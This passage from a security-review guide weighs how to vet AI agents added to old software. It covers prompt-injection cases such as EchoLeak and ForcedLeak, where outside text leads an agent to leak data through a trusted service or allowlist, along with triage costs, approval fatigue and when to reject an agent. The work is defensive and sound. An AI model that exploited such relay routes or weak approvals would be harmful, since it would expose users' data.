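| Case | Most useful steps | What the reviewer would have had to notice |
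|---|---|---|
| Excel | Unknown, perhaps reopening old flaws or limiting destinations | Microsoft has not published enough to tell |
| EchoLeak | Listing destinations and auditing allowlists | A trusted Teams service would fetch images from any address |
| ForcedLeak | Listing inputs and auditing allowlists | Strangers could write to customer records, and a trusted domain had expired |
| Code editors | Listing features that the agent can trigger | Saving certain files could start a program or send a request |
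| ServiceNow | Listing identities and auditing defaults | Every customer had the same secret, and an email address was enough to link an account |
| Google keys | Auditing old keys | Keys on public web pages would also open Gemini |

The steps fit these cases partly because the cases helped to shape them, which makes the list look better than it is. The right-hand column also makes each flaw look more obvious than it was at the time. For example, Google's own staff at first said its keys were behaving as intended.

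Some of the checks would probably have worked without hindsight. A program can find expired domains on an allowlist, and using the same secret for every customer is a well-known mistake. Recognising the Teams service as a relay would have been harder, because the reviewer would have had to consider what a trusted service does with an address it receives.

Nobody has published a fair test of the steps. In such a test, reviewers who knew nothing about the flaws in an unreleased product would follow the steps, and the testers would count the flaws they found, the flaws they missed and the harmless features they reported as dangerous.

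These cases give the least support to the step of reopening old flaws. It might have caught the Excel flaw if that flaw was old. At Microsoft, it could also have led someone to the 2021 report about link previews, and from there to the Teams service. The main argument for this step is that an agent can remove the barriers that justified a flaw's low rating. It will probably also take the most work, so the review needs a way to limit that work.

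### Costs and priorities

Suppose the accounting program has 2,000 unfixed flaws and reassessing each one takes half an hour. Reassessing them all would take 1,000 hours, or 25 weeks of one person's time. Few suppliers would delay a release that long for flaws they had already decided to ignore.

A reviewer could instead spend a minute on each ticket, asking whether outside text could lead the agent to the flaw, which would take about 33 hours. If the answer was yes for 60 flaws, reassessing them would take another 30 hours. The reviewer could then check the method by reassessing 100 randomly chosen flaws from the rest, which would take 50 hours. The whole job would take just under three weeks.

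Even if none of those 100 flaws is serious, as many as 58 of the 1,940 that failed the quick test could plausibly be, so the sample is mainly useful for catching failures of the quick sort. If even one is serious, the reviewer should find out why the sort missed it. An AI system could probably do the first sort much faster, since one searched the core of EPICS in under four hours, but a person should still check a sample of what it discards.

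For flaws and features that need a closer look, two questions settle most of the priorities.

| Can outside text lead the agent to it? | Does it allow harm beyond the agent's existing powers? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Fix it or block the route before release |
| Yes | No | Restrict the agent first |
| No | Yes | Record what blocks the route, and check again when a tool changes |
| No | No | Leave it in the backlog |

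The help-desk flaw belongs in the top row, and the invoice bug belongs in the second if the agent can already open every invoice.

A small company may not have three weeks either. Surapani and colleagues consider a verified identity and a check on every tool call essential even for the simplest deployment, with one organisation, one agent and a fixed set of tools. They rank logging next and would add the other controls as the system grows. Their scheme concerns the agent's authority, so the company should still spend a day checking its old keys and allowlists, which usually takes less time than checking old code.

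#### Too many approval requests

If the accounting agent asks for approval 200 times a day and each request takes 15 seconds to read, the bookkeeper spends 50 minutes a day reading them. If one request in 10,000 is malicious, the bookkeeper will see one about every 50 working days, and few people would still be reading carefully after approving thousands of harmless ones.

Surapani and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem how many approval requests to send, since too many lead people to approve without thinking and too few may come after the damage is done. Fixed rules can replace many of the requests. The program could allow small payments to accounts the company has paid before and ask the bookkeeper only about new recipients or unusual amounts. With ten requests a day, the bookkeeper would have time to read each one and call a supplier whose bank details had changed.

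#### Lost usefulness

Every limit removes something a user might have wanted. Restricting an agent to drafting replies takes the bookkeeper a few extra seconds per email, but the same limit would remove most of the value of an agent meant to answer customers overnight. None of the official bodies estimates this loss, and they weigh it differently. ETSI lets organisations consider the cost of a control and their own tolerance for risk. The six agencies want resilience, reversibility and containment to come before efficiency until security methods and standards mature. Mayer Brown suggests considering their recommendations alongside business priorities and the pace of innovation.

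The agencies' order is right for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending payroll data to a stranger. It is harder to justify for an agent that shows plain-text summaries of invoices to a bookkeeper who could read the invoices anyway. The company can reasonably accept more errors from that agent, because the worst likely result is a misleading summary that someone may catch.

### When not to add the agent

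The best time to decide against an agent is before anyone builds it. Under ETSI's specification, assessing security risks is part of deciding whether to create an AI system. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also suggest considering other ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping low-value tasks.

A security review should reject an agent if a stranger's text could lead it to cause serious, irreversible harm and nothing would reliably prevent that. A person who has to approve hundreds of requests a day is not a reliable safeguard, and neither is a filter that catches 95% of attacks. The company could reconsider if it found a way to remove the permission that makes the harm possible or to add a check the agent couldn't bypass.

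The answer should also be no, at least for now, if nobody can say what the agent would be able to reach, if it has no working off switch, or if nobody has time to read its logs. The joint guidance advises organisations to add components only to systems whose owners fully understand them and accept the risks. Many old products would fail that test because the people who wrote them have left. An isolated trial with invented data would let the company learn how the product behaves without putting customers at risk.

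Often a conventional feature is enough. To remind customers about late invoices, the accounting program needs only a list of unpaid invoices, a standard message and each customer's address on file. It doesn't have to read anyone's email, so a stranger can't use an email to feed it text. If the supplier later wants help with the replies, it could add a model that drafts answers in plain text and has no tools.
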